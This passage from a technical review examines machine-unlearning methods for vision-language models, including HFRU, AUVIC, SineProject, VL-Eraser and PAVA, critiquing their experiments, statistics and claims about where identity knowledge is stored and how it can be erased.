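They also tested relearning by fine-tuning each unlearned model on part of the forgotten visual data. After five epochs on 20% of that data, accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people rose from 29.3% to 30.6% for their method, from 29.1% to 37.4% for *MMUnlearner*'s, and from 38.6% to 42.9% for MANU, which forgets by pruning neurons. It is encouraging that their method regained 1.3 points and *MMUnlearner*'s regained 8.3, though the difference is about nine questions on this test. The relearning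 runs also seem to use a different set-up from the main results, because the same method's text-only score on forgotten people is 43.2% in the relearning runs and 35.8% in the main results.

### Wrong labels, then rewards

HFRU, a method by Jia and colleagues, removes knowledge that the public model Qwen2.5-VL-3B already has. In one experiment, the model forgets dogs and elephants in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. In another, it forgets three of ten public figures from the face collection VGGFace2, with 500 pictures of each.

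In the first stage, the original model captions each picture in the forget set. A program then replaces the target word with the name of another animal, so that "a close-up of a dog's face" becomes "a close-up of a rabbit's face", and a second language model corrects the grammar. For faces, a retained person's name replaces the true name. Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder on these wrong captions, mixed with correct captions for the retained pictures, breaks the association between the image and the word.

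This training works, but it also teaches the model to give false answers. After the first stage alone, the model confidently named the wrong animal for 29% of the forgotten pictures and the wrong person for 87% of the forgotten faces. Jia and colleagues call this object hallucination. They measure it narrowly, with an automated judge that counts an answer only if it gives one specific wrong animal or name, so "a cat or a fox" is not counted.

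The second stage trains the encoder by reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO. For each picture the model writes five answers, and each answer gets a reward r. The training then raises the probability of answers that beat the average of their group, in proportion to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

On a forgotten picture, the reward subtracts 0.3 for each mention of the target or a synonym and adds 0.5 if the answer contains a broader term, such as "animal". On a retained picture, the reward is 1 if the right word appears and 0 otherwise. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

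Suppose the five answers to a dog photograph mention "dog", "dog", "rabbit", "rabbit" and "animal", once each. Their rewards are −0.3, −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.5, which give A values of −0.96, −0.96, 0.07, 0.07 and 1.78, so training strongly favours "animal". Without the bonus, "rabbit" and "animal" would both have an A of 0.82, and training would not favour "animal" over the invented "rabbit". When Jia and colleagues removed the bonus, hallucination rose from 0.25% to 27% on animals and from 1.3% to 99.7% on faces.

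They also prove that the bonus lowers the hallucination rate of the ideal solution. Under the penalty on drift, the ideal probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising the reward of some answers lowers the probability of every answer without a bonus. The proof assumes that a hallucinated answer never contains the broader term, but a hallucinated answer such as "The animal is a rabbit" does contain it and would receive the full bonus.

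For people, the "broader term" is the word "sorry", so the reward trains the model to apologise. This makes the face experiment closer to training a refusal than to replacing a name with a wider category.

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Forgetting is the share of answers about forgotten pictures that avoid the target. The last column is the average score on four public tests of general visual ability.

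| Stages used | Forgetting, open question | Forgetting, yes/no question | Retention, open question | Hallucination | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals: none | 5.0 | 1.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Animals: wrong labels | 71.0 | 70.0 | 95.6 | 29.0 | 60.4 |
| Animals: rewards | 97.8 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Animals: both | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 59.9 |
| Faces: none | 22.3 | 1.3 | 80.6 | 3.7 | 59.9 |
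| Faces: wrong labels | 99.7 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 60.5 |
| Faces: rewards | 99.7 | 50.3 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 60.3 |
| Faces: both | 99.7 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 1.3 | 60.5 |

Forgetting faces requires the first stage, though forgetting animals hardly does. After reward training alone, the model no longer named the forgotten people but still confirmed their identity about half the time. Jia and colleagues attribute this failure to changing the backbone, but here the backbone was frozen, so the form of the training signal evidently matters as well as the part it trains. Their comparison still favours training only the encoder, since forgetting on yes/no questions dropped sharply when all parameters, including the backbone, were trained. Lin and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same people, also found encoder-only methods more effective on such questions.

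HFRU's forgetting carried over to sketches, a style Jia and colleagues kept out of training. The model avoided the target in 99.5% of open answers about sketches and kept 95.1% of the retained categories. An encoder that had memorised particular photographs would not do this. However, the reinforcement stage for animals took about 12 hours on four GPUs, compared with ten minutes for the wrong labels.

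Encoder-only training was not enough for Qwen3-VL-4B, which tended to name the wrong person when it failed to recognise a face. Before any unlearning, it did this for 66% of the pictures to be forgotten, and reward training alone only reduced the rate to 58%. In a sample answer, the model offers a name, retracts it, reconsiders and ends with an apology, which earns the reward. To stop this, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model in the first stage, including the backbone, on replies such as "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to identify the person in the image." The hallucination rate then fell to 1%. Training the encoder can remove recognition, but a model that doesn't already tend to admit ignorance may also need backbone training to learn to do so.

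### Look-alikes and group photographs

The retained faces in HFRU's test are the seven people whose names the reward trained the model to give. Their score rose from 80.6% to 99.7%, which is a sign of extra training, and the test does not measure whether the model still recognises other celebrities. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on other celebrities directly in *AUVIC*. When they applied gradient ascent to pictures of Donald Trump in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's recall of his name fell from 93% to 3%. Recall also fell to 11% for Joe Biden and 23% for Boris Johnson, but stayed high for Taylor Swift. The paper does not specify which parts of the model gradient ascent trained, so the spillover may be due as much to the loss as to the encoder.

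Their own method changes only the encoder, using rank-32 LoRA adapters. A small generator network alters each image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, to make the target's name as probable as possible. The encoder trains to suppress the name even on the altered image, and the two networks train in turn. Further loss terms keep the model's output stable between clean and altered images, and keep it naming a changing selection of similar people. The method selects those people by comparing the vectors for their names in the model's vocabulary, which is odd because the damage they measured correlates with how similar the faces are.

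On group photographs that included the target, the model omitted the forgotten person 97.0% of the time, averaged over several targets. For example, it described a picture of Biden and Trump as "Joe Biden and a man with blonde hair". It still recognised other people in 75.3% of cases, against 30.1% after gradient ascent. Chen and colleagues had removed every picture that the original model misidentified, so the starting score should be near 100%, and about a quarter of the other identifications were lost. In an ablation with Trump as the target, switching off the adaptive choice of protected people lowered their recognition from 83.2% to 64.6%.

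### The facts remain in text

An encoder edit can leave much of what a model knows about a person intact. The clearest example is the follow-up to Visual Knowledge Distillation, *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). On UMU-Bench, another unlearning benchmark, its method cut LLaVA's accuracy on image questions about forgotten people from 76.0% to 44.2%. Accuracy on text-only questions about the same people stayed at 82.0%, as it should after an encoder edit.

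This is a defect for a deletion request, because a user can get the name from a caption, a reverse image search or even a badge in the photograph, which the encoder is still supposed to be able to read. *AIM* also trains only the encoder and has the same limitation, and it suggests adding a separate method for the language model. The limitation also applies to harmful instructions that a model learned from text.

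If a provider only wants to stop the model from identifying faces, the model should keep what it knows from text. The same can apply to copyright, if the concern is that the model recognises and describes a character's appearance and not that it knows the character's published history. Jia and colleagues cite privacy, copyright and bias as motives for HFRU, but they don't test the model with text-only questions, so their results bear only on the visual half of a privacy request.

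### Damage to other pictures

Every image passes through the encoder, and the experiments confirm that careless training there harms performance on images unrelated to the target. The clearest case is Wang and colleagues' unprotected run, where the score on celebrities fell from 47.4% to 19.8%. With the mask and distillation, it fell by half a point, even though the retain set contained no celebrities. However, all of these images show people, and their experiments did not test charts, documents or street scenes.

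HFRU's four public benchmarks do cover such material, and the average did not fall. But a steady benchmark score is weak evidence that nearby visual knowledge survived. In the same experiments on animals, gradient ascent on the encoder and backbone together left only 8.1% of the retained categories in the model's descriptions, while general ability fell only from 59.9% to 59.2%. *AUVIC*'s loss of a quarter of the other people suggests that the damage falls on faces close to the target.

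Unlearning a person in the encoder can also damage the model's perception of other details in that person's portrait. After *AIM*'s encoder update, 82.7% of answers to questions about visible details such as glasses kept the meaning they had before unlearning, compared with 33.3% for *MMUnlearner*'s method. So an encoder can stop recognizing a face and still perceive the rest of the image, at least when the update is small and constrained. None of these studies has unlearned one public figure in the encoder and then tested recognition of hundreds of others who appeared in neither the forget set nor the retain set, which would directly measure the remaining risk to recognition of other people.

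## Unlearning in the projector

The projector comes right after the encoder, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B it has 21 million weights, about one-fourteenth as many as the encoder. It is an appealing place to unlearn because training so few weights takes little compute. Every image also reaches the backbone through the projector, so a small change there can break the link between a face and the information about that person stored in the backbone.

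The projector's position also makes it risky to change. It has only two matrices and applies both to all 576 vectors of every picture, whether a patch shows a face, a road sign or part of a bar chart. An update that shifts the vectors for one person's features will also shift the vectors for many unrelated patches, unless the training data or the form of the update prevents it.

The most detailed study of this risk is SineProject (Garg et al., CVPR 2026). Unlearned models commonly refuse harmless questions along with harmful ones, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the projector. Their remedy is to limit how far each projector weight can move.

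### Condition numbers and alignment drift

Their diagnosis relies on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs. Garg and colleagues take the derivatives with respect to the weights, so each entry gives the change in one output when one weight changes slightly. Take a toy projector with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and two outputs:

y₁ = θ₁ + θ₂

y₂ = θ₁ + 1.001 θ₂

Suppose the Jacobian of two outputs, y₁ and y₂, with respect to two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). Its singular values, which are the largest and smallest factors by which it can stretch a vector, are about 2.0005 and 0.0005. The condition number is the largest divided by the smallest, or about 4,000. Raising both weights together moves the outputs a lot, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount hardly moves them. To raise y₂ by 0.1 without changing y₁, training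 has to raise θ₂ by 100 and lower θ₁ by 100. Training tends to be unstable when the condition number is high, because some corrections need enormous changes in the weights.

Garg and colleagues use the term "alignment drift" for the gradual loss of the match between projected image vectors and text vectors during unlearning. They took 100 pictures with their captions and measured how closely each image vector pointed in the same direction as each caption vector. At the start, the matching pairs were clearly more similar than the rest. After seven epochs of ordinary unlearning, this difference was smaller, and more of the wrong pairs had similar vectors. A second measure, the modality integration rate, describes how well the backbone blends the two kinds of vector, and its healthy range is 2.5 to 3.0. Ordinary unlearning ended at 4.68. SineProject ended near 2.7 according to the main text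 but at 2.34 in the ablations, which is below the healthy range.

In Garg and colleagues' epoch-by-epoch record, ordinary unlearning raised the condition number of W₂, the second projector matrix, from 1.22 million at epoch 1 to 4.01 million at epoch 7, a factor of 3.3. With SineProject, it fell from 9,800 to 730 over the same period. Garg and colleagues write that ordinary unlearning raises the projector's condition number by three to four orders of magnitude, but that is the gap between the two methods at epoch 7. Unless most of the increase came before the first measurement, ordinary unlearning made an already ill-conditioned matrix somewhat worse.

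These figures are also condition numbers of the weight matrices themselves. The theory concerns a different matrix, the Jacobian with respect to the weights.

### The bounded update

SineProject freezes the projector's original matrices, W₁ and W₂, and adds a trainable matrix of the same shape to each, passed through a sine:

F(x) = (W₂ + sin(ΔW₂)) φ((W₁ + sin(ΔW₁))x + b₁) + b₂

The sine acts on each entry separately, so no weight can move more than 1 from its original value. Training updates ΔW₁, ΔW₂, the constants b₁ and b₂, and rank-32 LoRA adapters in the backbone. The vision encoder and the backbone's original weights stay frozen. The ordinary training used for comparison differs only in that it updates W₁ and W₂ directly. The sine adds less than 1% to training time.

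The theorem behind the method compares a standard projector with one whose weights are sin(W₁) and sin(W₂), without the frozen part. In the standard projector, the derivative of the output with respect to W₁ is

(W₂ D) ⊗ xᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of φ, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. This derivative grows without limit as W₂ grows. In the sine version, W₂ enters only through sin(W₂), so the derivative stays bounded however large W₂ becomes. Garg and colleagues prove this for each block of the Jacobian, with an exception for growth through b₁, and conclude that the sine projector is better conditioned.

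Bounded derivatives alone don't establish that conclusion, because the condition number also depends on the smallest singular value. Every entry of the toy Jacobian above is about 1, yet its condition number is 4,000. The proof therefore assumes that the smallest singular value of the sine version stays away from zero. The argument about the standard projector also has a gap, because it treats the smallest singular value as fixed while the largest grows. Multiplying every entry of W₂ by ten will usually raise both, so their ratio need not grow.

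The theorem describes weights that grow without limit, but this did not happen in the experiments. The norm of W₂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) stayed near 51.6 throughout training for both methods, and Garg and colleagues cite this to rule out growing weights as the cause of the drift. The bound is also loose, because a 4096 × 4096 matrix with this norm has a typical entry of about 0.013, and the sine lets each weight move by roughly 80 times that.

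### SafeEraser and the refusal of harmless questions

The main test bed is SafeEraser, a benchmark for removing harmful behaviour from vision-language models. It has 28,800 question-answer pairs, half to forget and half to retain. A quarter of the pairs have no picture. An automated classifier measures how often harmful requests still succeed. The benchmark also measures how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which is called the safe answer refusal rate.

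Preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer refusals on the forget set, is the loss that works best. SafeEraser adds prompt decoupling, which gives text-only examples and image examples separate loss terms. The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.1 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
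| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference optimisation, prompt decoupling | 0.2 | 100 | 30.3 |
| The same with SineProject | 0.1 | 100 | 25.8 |

The last column must count more than refusals, presumably garbled replies too, because gradient ascent scores 100% there without refusing any harmful requests. Prompt decoupling brings the largest improvement, about 70 points. SineProject adds 4.5 points on the 7B model and 2.2 on the 13B model, where the rate fell from 27.3% to 25.1%. Garg and colleagues report the 7B difference as significant at the 5% level from three runs of each method, but a t value of 4.12 with two degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p of about 0.054. The 13B difference is significant at the 5% level.

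With other losses, SineProject gives almost no gain. Under gradient difference with prompt decoupling, the refusal rate was 28.0% without SineProject and 27.2% with it. Under KL minimisation, the rates were 28.9% and 28.4%.

Garg and colleagues also checked whether the refusals that SineProject avoided were mistakes. They read 150 questions that the ordinary model refused and the SineProject model answered, and judged that 87.3% deserved an answer. They didn't know which model had refused. One of the questions was "What is the person in the foreground holding?" They also judged that 24% of 75 questions that both models refused were harmless, so SineProject reduced excessive refusal but didn't end it.

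The refusal figures don't show how much general visual ability the models lost. On MMBench, a test of general image understanding that Kwon and colleagues also used, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 64.2% to 26.0% after preference optimisation with prompt decoupling, and the 13B model fell from 68.3% to 23.4%. These were the largest losses in the experiment, and keeping the projector well conditioned with SineProject barely reduced them, giving scores of 26.4% and 24.1%. The 7B model's scores on five other public tests stayed within about three points of its starting scores.

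The results on MLLMU-Bench are weaker. When 5% of the people were to be forgotten, SineProject combined with NPO scored 43.3% on them, compared with 45.6% for NPO alone and 51.7% for the starting model. Accuracy on retained people was 43.2% with SineProject and 42.9% without it. A two-point difference is small on this benchmark, and both methods remain far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Garg and colleagues write that they reimplemented the baselines, but their scores for the starting model and gradient ascent match those of Liu and colleagues to the decimal, so the comparison probably mixes runs from two laboratories. At 10%, the SineProject model scored 56.4% on real celebrities, compared with 51.8% for the starting model, and there is no obvious reason why unlearning would raise this score.

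SineProject had a clearer advantage in a test of repeated deletion. Garg and colleagues removed 25 people at a time, in five rounds. After the last round, plain NPO's accuracy on the first 25 people had climbed back from 45.6% to 56.2%, above the starting model's score, while SineProject's had risen only from 43.3% to 44.5%.

### Where the improvement comes from

A run that adds ΔW to the projector without the sine, with the same starting values and training settings, would show whether the sine matters. The published ablations don't include one. The closest comparison is direct training, since a directly trained matrix is the original plus a change. The ablations on SafeEraser with the 7B model compare direct training with several other updates.

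| Projector update | Condition number of W₂ | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 1,010,000 | 30.3 |
| Direct, with spectral normalisation | 115,000 | 28.7 |
| Direct, weights clipped to [−1, 1] | 93,200 | 34.1 |
| LoRA at rank 32 | 384,000 | 33.8 |
| W + sigmoid(ΔW) | 11,300 | 32.3 |
| W + tanh(ΔW) | 820 | 28.1 |
| W + sin(ΔW) | 540 | 25.8 |

Spectral normalisation limits a matrix's largest singular value. The sigmoid and tanh also have bounded output, but the sigmoid's output is always positive, so it pushes every weight upwards.

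Tanh and sine are both nearly the identity close to zero. For an entry of 0.013, sin(x) differs from x by about three parts in 100,000 and tanh(x) by about six. If the updates were as small as the weights, the methods in the last two rows would be practically the same as a plain additive update. The 2.3-point gap between tanh and sine therefore suggests that either the updates were much larger or something besides the function differed between runs.

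The starting values of ΔW could explain some of the difference, because adding random numbers to a nearly singular matrix tends to raise its smallest singular value, which would lower the condition number even without the sine. At epoch 1, SineProject's condition number was already more than 100 times lower than that of direct training. However, the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the starting values. In one, they come from a standard random scheme, which for a matrix of this size produces entries about as large as those of W₂. In the other, they cluster around 1.0, so the sine would add about 0.84 to every weight, roughly 65 times a weight's typical size. Either would alter the pre-trained projector before training begins, so the published description probably omits a detail.

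Another robustness test has the same problem. Garg and colleagues replaced sin(ΔW) with sin(ΔW + π/2), which is close to 1 when ΔW is small, and the refusal rate changed by less than 0.2 points. Adding about 1 to millions of weights of typical size 0.013 should have broken the projector, at least until training repaired it.

The condition number is also a poor predictor of refusals. In the SineProject run, the refusal rate rose from 16.2% to 25.8% while the condition number improved by a factor of 13. A projector with a single matrix, trained directly, had a condition number of 32,000 but refused 12.8% of harmless questions, half the rate of the standard two-matrix projector with SineProject, whose condition number was 540. But the single-matrix model gave slightly worse answers on the retain set, with a text-overlap score of 62.1 against 65.8.

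Garg and colleagues extended the method to five more models, and refusals of harmless questions fell in all of them.

| Model | Projector | Direct training (%) | SineProject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-matrix network | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| VILA | Two-matrix network | 32.4 | 27.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Two-matrix network | 31.2 | 26.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 36.2 | 29.4 |
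| Qwen-VL | Attention-based resampler | 37.8 | 30.2 |

In the last three models, the attention layers stayed frozen and the sine was applied only to the final matrix that feeds the backbone. The consistent results are good evidence that the full recipe helps, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because these three models had lower condition numbers under direct training than the LLaVA family and refused more. It is unclear where the method would apply in models such as Flamingo, which connect vision and language across many layers of the backbone.

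The backbone's LoRA adapters were trainable in both arms of the comparison, so the arms differ only in the projector's update, and the 4.5-point gap can fairly be attributed to that update. The forgetting itself may still have happened in the backbone. Text-only harmful requests never pass through the projector, so any change in the answers to them must come from the adapters. The adapters probably also caused some of the refusals of harmless questions. For example, the ordinary model refused to answer "Who was Harriet Tubman?", which needs no picture, while SineProject answered it.

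The obvious control is to freeze the original projector and train only the adapters. If that model refused fewer than 25.8% of harmless questions at the same level of forgetting, it would be best not to update the projector.

### Erased or only disconnected

If unlearning only scrambles the projected vectors for a face, the person's address may still be in the backbone. *VL-Eraser*, also from CVPR 2026, introduced two tests for this situation. *VL-Eraser* (2026) applies them to gradient ascent on MLLMU-Bench, with a small learning rate of 0.000002 to avoid collapse, and measures progress before training and after each epoch with the score

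forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

On four-option questions, a model that falls from 51.2% accuracy to the 25% of random guessing scores only 0.51. A value near 1, which is supposed to mean that the knowledge is gone, therefore requires the model to avoid the right answer.

The first test uses questions that name the forgotten people, without a picture. Correct answers show that the facts are still in the backbone. The second test puts the original projector back into the unlearned model and repeats the image questions. If accuracy recovers, the unlearning mostly changed how the projector translates the picture. If accuracy stays low, the result is harder to interpret, because the backbone may have lost the facts or may only have learned to avoid stating them.

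According to Paper Notes' *VL-Eraser*, a summary on a website about research papers, gradient ascent seemed to make the model forget on ordinary image questions, but forget quality hardly rose on text-only questions or when the original projector was restored. Most of the apparent forgetting therefore came from a broken connection between the vision encoder and the language model. The test with the original projector covered only gradient ascent, so it does not show that NPO or more selective methods fail in the same way.

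Another gradient ascent experiment, by Huo and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Text-only accuracy on the forgotten people fell more than image accuracy, so something in the backbone must have changed. How much of the forgetting is only disconnection may depend on the learning rate, the mix of text and image examples, and which layers have LoRA adapters.

Some methods aim only for disconnection, such as the one by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), which trains the projector together with the encoder. But if the weights are public, a disconnection in the projector is easy to reverse, because anyone who kept the earlier version can copy the old projector back without training. SineProject even keeps the original matrices as a separate term in its formula. Garg and colleagues did not test copying the old projector back, which would also have shown how much of the forgetting they reported came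 from the adapters.

*VL-Eraser*'s own method tries to avoid the problem by not pushing accuracy down during training. It first copies the unwanted knowledge into LoRA adapters, then subtracts the adapters from the model. The adapters are attached to the feed-forward layers of each transformer block, which process every vector separately and which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. The procedure, "vacuum distillation" followed by deletion, has three steps.

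1. Run the retained images through the model and find the directions in the layers' input that they do not use. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions.
2. Freeze the original weights W and train the adapter A on the forget set, so that the output of AP points in the same direction as the output of W. An ordinary loss on the correct answers has equal weight in the training.
3. Replace W with W − AP.

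AP should output roughly zero for a retained image, so that the subtraction changes almost nothing, and should cancel the layer's output for a forgotten one. The cancellation isn't guaranteed, because the training in step 2 compares only the directions of the two outputs, and only the loss on answers influences the length of AP's output. If AP's output has the right direction but half the length, half of the layer's original output remains.

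Step 1 also protects only a small share of the directions in the backbone. With 5% of the invented people to forget, the retained portraits and the celebrities together make at most 628 pictures. Each contributes one averaged vector, and the vectors inside LLaVA-1.5-7B's backbone have 4,096 numbers, so the retained pictures can use at most 628 directions. The method treats the other directions, at least 3,468 of them, as free, but other photographs may well rely on some of these.

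Paper Notes gives these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on multiple-choice image questions, in percent correct.

| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| NPO | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| *MMUnlearner*'s method | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| VL-Eraser | 26.2 | 43.4 |
| VL-Eraser without the projection P | 25.4 | 36.6 |

VL-Eraser's accuracy on the forgotten people was within about one point of random guessing, and it kept more knowledge of the retained people than any other method in the table. Without the projection, accuracy on retained people was 6.8 points lower. Even with it, accuracy was 4.5 points below the starting model's, so the protected directions did not cover everything needed to preserve it. Training took 465 seconds, about the same as NPO and far less than the 8,163 seconds for *MMUnlearner*'s method, which also trains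 on the retain set.

VL-Eraser changes the feed-forward layers but not the projector, so putting the original projector back would restore nothing. Text-only questions are therefore a more informative test of this method, and Paper Notes reports that its lead over the other methods was larger on them than on image questions. The method computes P from images alone, so it gives less protection to knowledge of retained people in text.

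## Unlearning in the language backbone

VL-Eraser edits the backbone's feed-forward (MLP) layers. Ko and colleagues tested whether these layers hold the link between a face and the facts about that person, then limited unlearning to the layers they found to hold it.

There was a practical reason to look for a precise location. A company that receives a deletion request after releasing a model may no longer have the data for a retain set, and collecting it again means handling other people's personal information. Without a retain set, a method has to limit the damage largely by choosing which weights to change.

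### Three tests of where an identity sits

The backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP module. Causal tracing uses three runs to measure which of these modules carry the identity while the model answers.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the right face and the question "Where does this person live?"
2. In the corrupted run, another person's photograph replaces the right one and the question stays the same.
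3. In the restored run, the wrong photograph stays, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one module, at one group of tokens, with its value from the clean run.

Each run gets a score S, the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer. The importance of a module is then

indirect effect = S(restored) − S(corrupted)

Suppose S is −1 with the right face and −9 with the wrong one. If restoring the MLP output of layer 9 at the image tokens raises S to −6, that module has an indirect effect of 3. For text-only questions, Ko and colleagues swapped the name instead of the photograph.

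The MLP modules had the largest effect at the tokens that carry the identity, in layers 0 to 5 for a name and 7 to 12 for a face. The effect of attention peaked at the last token of the prompt, in the middle and later layers, where the model gathers the information it uses to begin its answer.

A large indirect effect doesn't prove that a module stores information, because the information may only pass through it. The second test, weight transplant, addresses this. Ko and colleagues took the model from before it learned the invented people and copied in weights from the starting model, which had learned them. They copied MLP weights, attention weights or both, adding one layer at a time from layer 0, and recorded how much S rose on the forget set. The MLP weights alone recovered about 80% of the gain from copying both, and the attention weights alone recovered 58%. These shares add up to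 more than 100%, so their contributions overlap. The gain from each added MLP layer was largest at layers 8 to 15, which partly coincide with the band that tracing found for faces.

The third test estimates whether changing a module would disturb ordinary vision. It uses the paired questions about identity and appearance that Ko and colleagues asked about each forgotten person's photograph. For every weight, they computed the average squared gradient of S on the identity questions and on the appearance questions. This quantity, the diagonal Fisher information, estimates how much the answers depend on that weight. A module's Fisher overlap is the cosine similarity between its weights' values on the two sets of questions.

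Suppose a module has two weights. If identity questions give the values (4, 1) and appearance questions give (1, 4), the overlap is 8/17, or 0.47. If both give (4, 1), the overlap is 1, and the weight that matters most for identity also matters most for perception.

The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and projector, lower in the backbone's attention modules and lowest in its MLPs. Ko and colleagues conclude that the MLPs are the safest of these components to edit. All three tests gave the same pattern on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

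The overlap in the encoder is high partly because of how the test is designed. In LLaVA, the encoder processes the photograph before it receives any question, so its activations are identical for both sets of questions. A weight's gradient combines its input activation with an error signal from the output, so only the error signal can differ between the two sets. Squaring the gradients also discards their signs, so two tasks can overlap heavily without pushing the weights in opposite directions. *AIM*, from the same group, trains only the encoder and still preserves most answers about visible details, so a high overlap doesn't rule out a careful edit there.

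### Whether fine-tuning decided the location

A transplant can find facts only in weights that fine-tuning changed. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned their starting models with LoRA but don't say which modules had adapters at that stage. If only the attention modules had them, copying the MLP weights would have recovered nothing. The encoder and projector also stayed the same in every transplant, so the 80% and 58% results are a comparison of two kinds of module inside the backbone, not evidence that the backbone stores more than the encoder.

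Causal tracing should depend less on the adapters, because it follows information through the whole network, most of which predates the fine-tuning. To check its stability, Ko and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately for five groups of 25 people. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.947, and pairs of groups shared an average of 6.6 of their top seven layers. They conclude that the band is largely a property of the model. But the model learned about all five groups in the same fine-tuning run, so the agreement could also come from the training recipe. Tracing celebrities that the model had learned about before fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations. Ko and colleagues also acknowledge that curated profiles may produce sharper patterns than facts repeated in many forms on the web.

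It is also unclear what the layers store, because names and faces use separate bands. Jane Doe's home town is the same fact whether the question gives her name or shows her picture. If layers 7 to 12 stored the town, a question with her name should need them too, but tracing found little overlap between the two bands. Those layers may instead link a face to a known person. Editing them would then break that link inside the backbone, as an encoder edit does earlier in the model, but the town would still be stored. This is one reading of the traces, and the transplant doesn't settle it.

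### PAVA, an edit to the selected layers

The method that Ko and colleagues built on these tests is Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring (PAVA). It ranks the MLP layers by their indirect effect at the image tokens, leaves out layers 0 and 1, and keeps the top quarter. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this selects layers 7 to 10, 13 to 15, and 18. Layers 11 and 12 miss the cut although they lie within the band for faces. Rank-8 LoRA adapters go on the selected MLPs, and every other weight stays frozen. The loss is

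L = NPO(identity questions) + λ × L(appearance questions)

with λ = 3. The second term is the anchor. Before unlearning, the model answers questions about the hair, clothes and background in each forget image, and those answers become its training targets. The forget images therefore supply both the behaviour to remove and the behaviour to keep.

GPT-4o mini judged each answer for correctness, meaning whether it shares any specific fact with the true answer, and relevance, meaning whether it is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a "where" question. Successful forgetting should lower correctness and leave relevance high. The table gives correctness, in percent, on image questions in MLLMU-Bench when 5% of the people are to be forgotten.

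| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, forgotten | LLaVA-1.5-7B, retained | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, forgotten | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.0 | 71.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.0 | 51.8 | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| PAVA | 46.0 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 74.9 |
| Gradient difference (uses a retain set) | 44.0 | 66.5 | 54.0 | 87.9 |
| KL minimisation (uses a retain set) | 52.0 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 83.7 |

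Among the methods without a retain set, PAVA had the best balance on both models, though the evidence is much stronger for Qwen. All the scores on forgotten people are multiples of two, which implies 50 questions, so PAVA's eight-point lead over NPO on LLaVA is a difference of four questions, compared with twelve questions on Qwen. Each score has a standard error of about seven points, and every result comes from a single run.

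Relevance on LLaVA fell from 88% to 76% under both gradient ascent and NPO, but only to 86% under PAVA. Some of the apparent forgetting under gradient ascent and NPO was therefore a loss of the ability to answer at all. On Qwen, relevance stayed at 98% or above for every method, so it doesn't distinguish them.

When a retain set is available, the case for PAVA is weaker. On LLaVA, gradient difference produced slightly more forgetting than PAVA and preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept. It also cut the score on forgotten people to 34% on a separate fill-in-the-blank test, against 56% for PAVA. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, both methods reduced correctness on forgotten people from 80% to 62%, but correctness on retained people was 84.2% with gradient difference and 75.1% with PAVA. NPO reached the same level of forgetting, but correctness on retained people was only 62.1%.

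Forgetting also weakened when Ko and colleagues doubled the number of people to forget and lowered the learning rates. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctness fell only from 89% to 73% on the forgotten people and stayed at 78.4% on the retained people. In a test on ReMem with one person to forget, LLaVA's exact recall of that person's details fell from 93% to 37%, while recall for the others stayed at 96%. NPO reduced recall of the person's details further, to 23%, but recall for the others dropped to 70%.

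In Ko and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, the anchor worked as intended. At equal levels of forgetting, PAVA outscored the same layer-restricted update without the anchor. The gap grew as forgetting deepened, reaching 7.0 points on new questions about hair, clothes and similar details, and 6.5 points on open-ended questions about the forget images. Gradient difference did worst on this test. Its retain examples protect other people but don't directly protect the ordinary content of a forgotten person's portrait. Ko and colleagues did not test charts, documents or other general images, so PAVA's effect on general visual ability is still unknown.

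### The choice of layers

The next table shows how much the location matters. Ko and colleagues applied NPO without the anchor to different parts of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone. The groups of MLP layers are the same size but rank differently in the causal trace.

| Part updated | Correct on forgotten people (%) | Correct on retained people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole backbone | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MLP layers, highest effect | 50.0 | 76.8 |
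| MLP layers, middle | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP layers, lowest effect | 16.0 | 17.2 |
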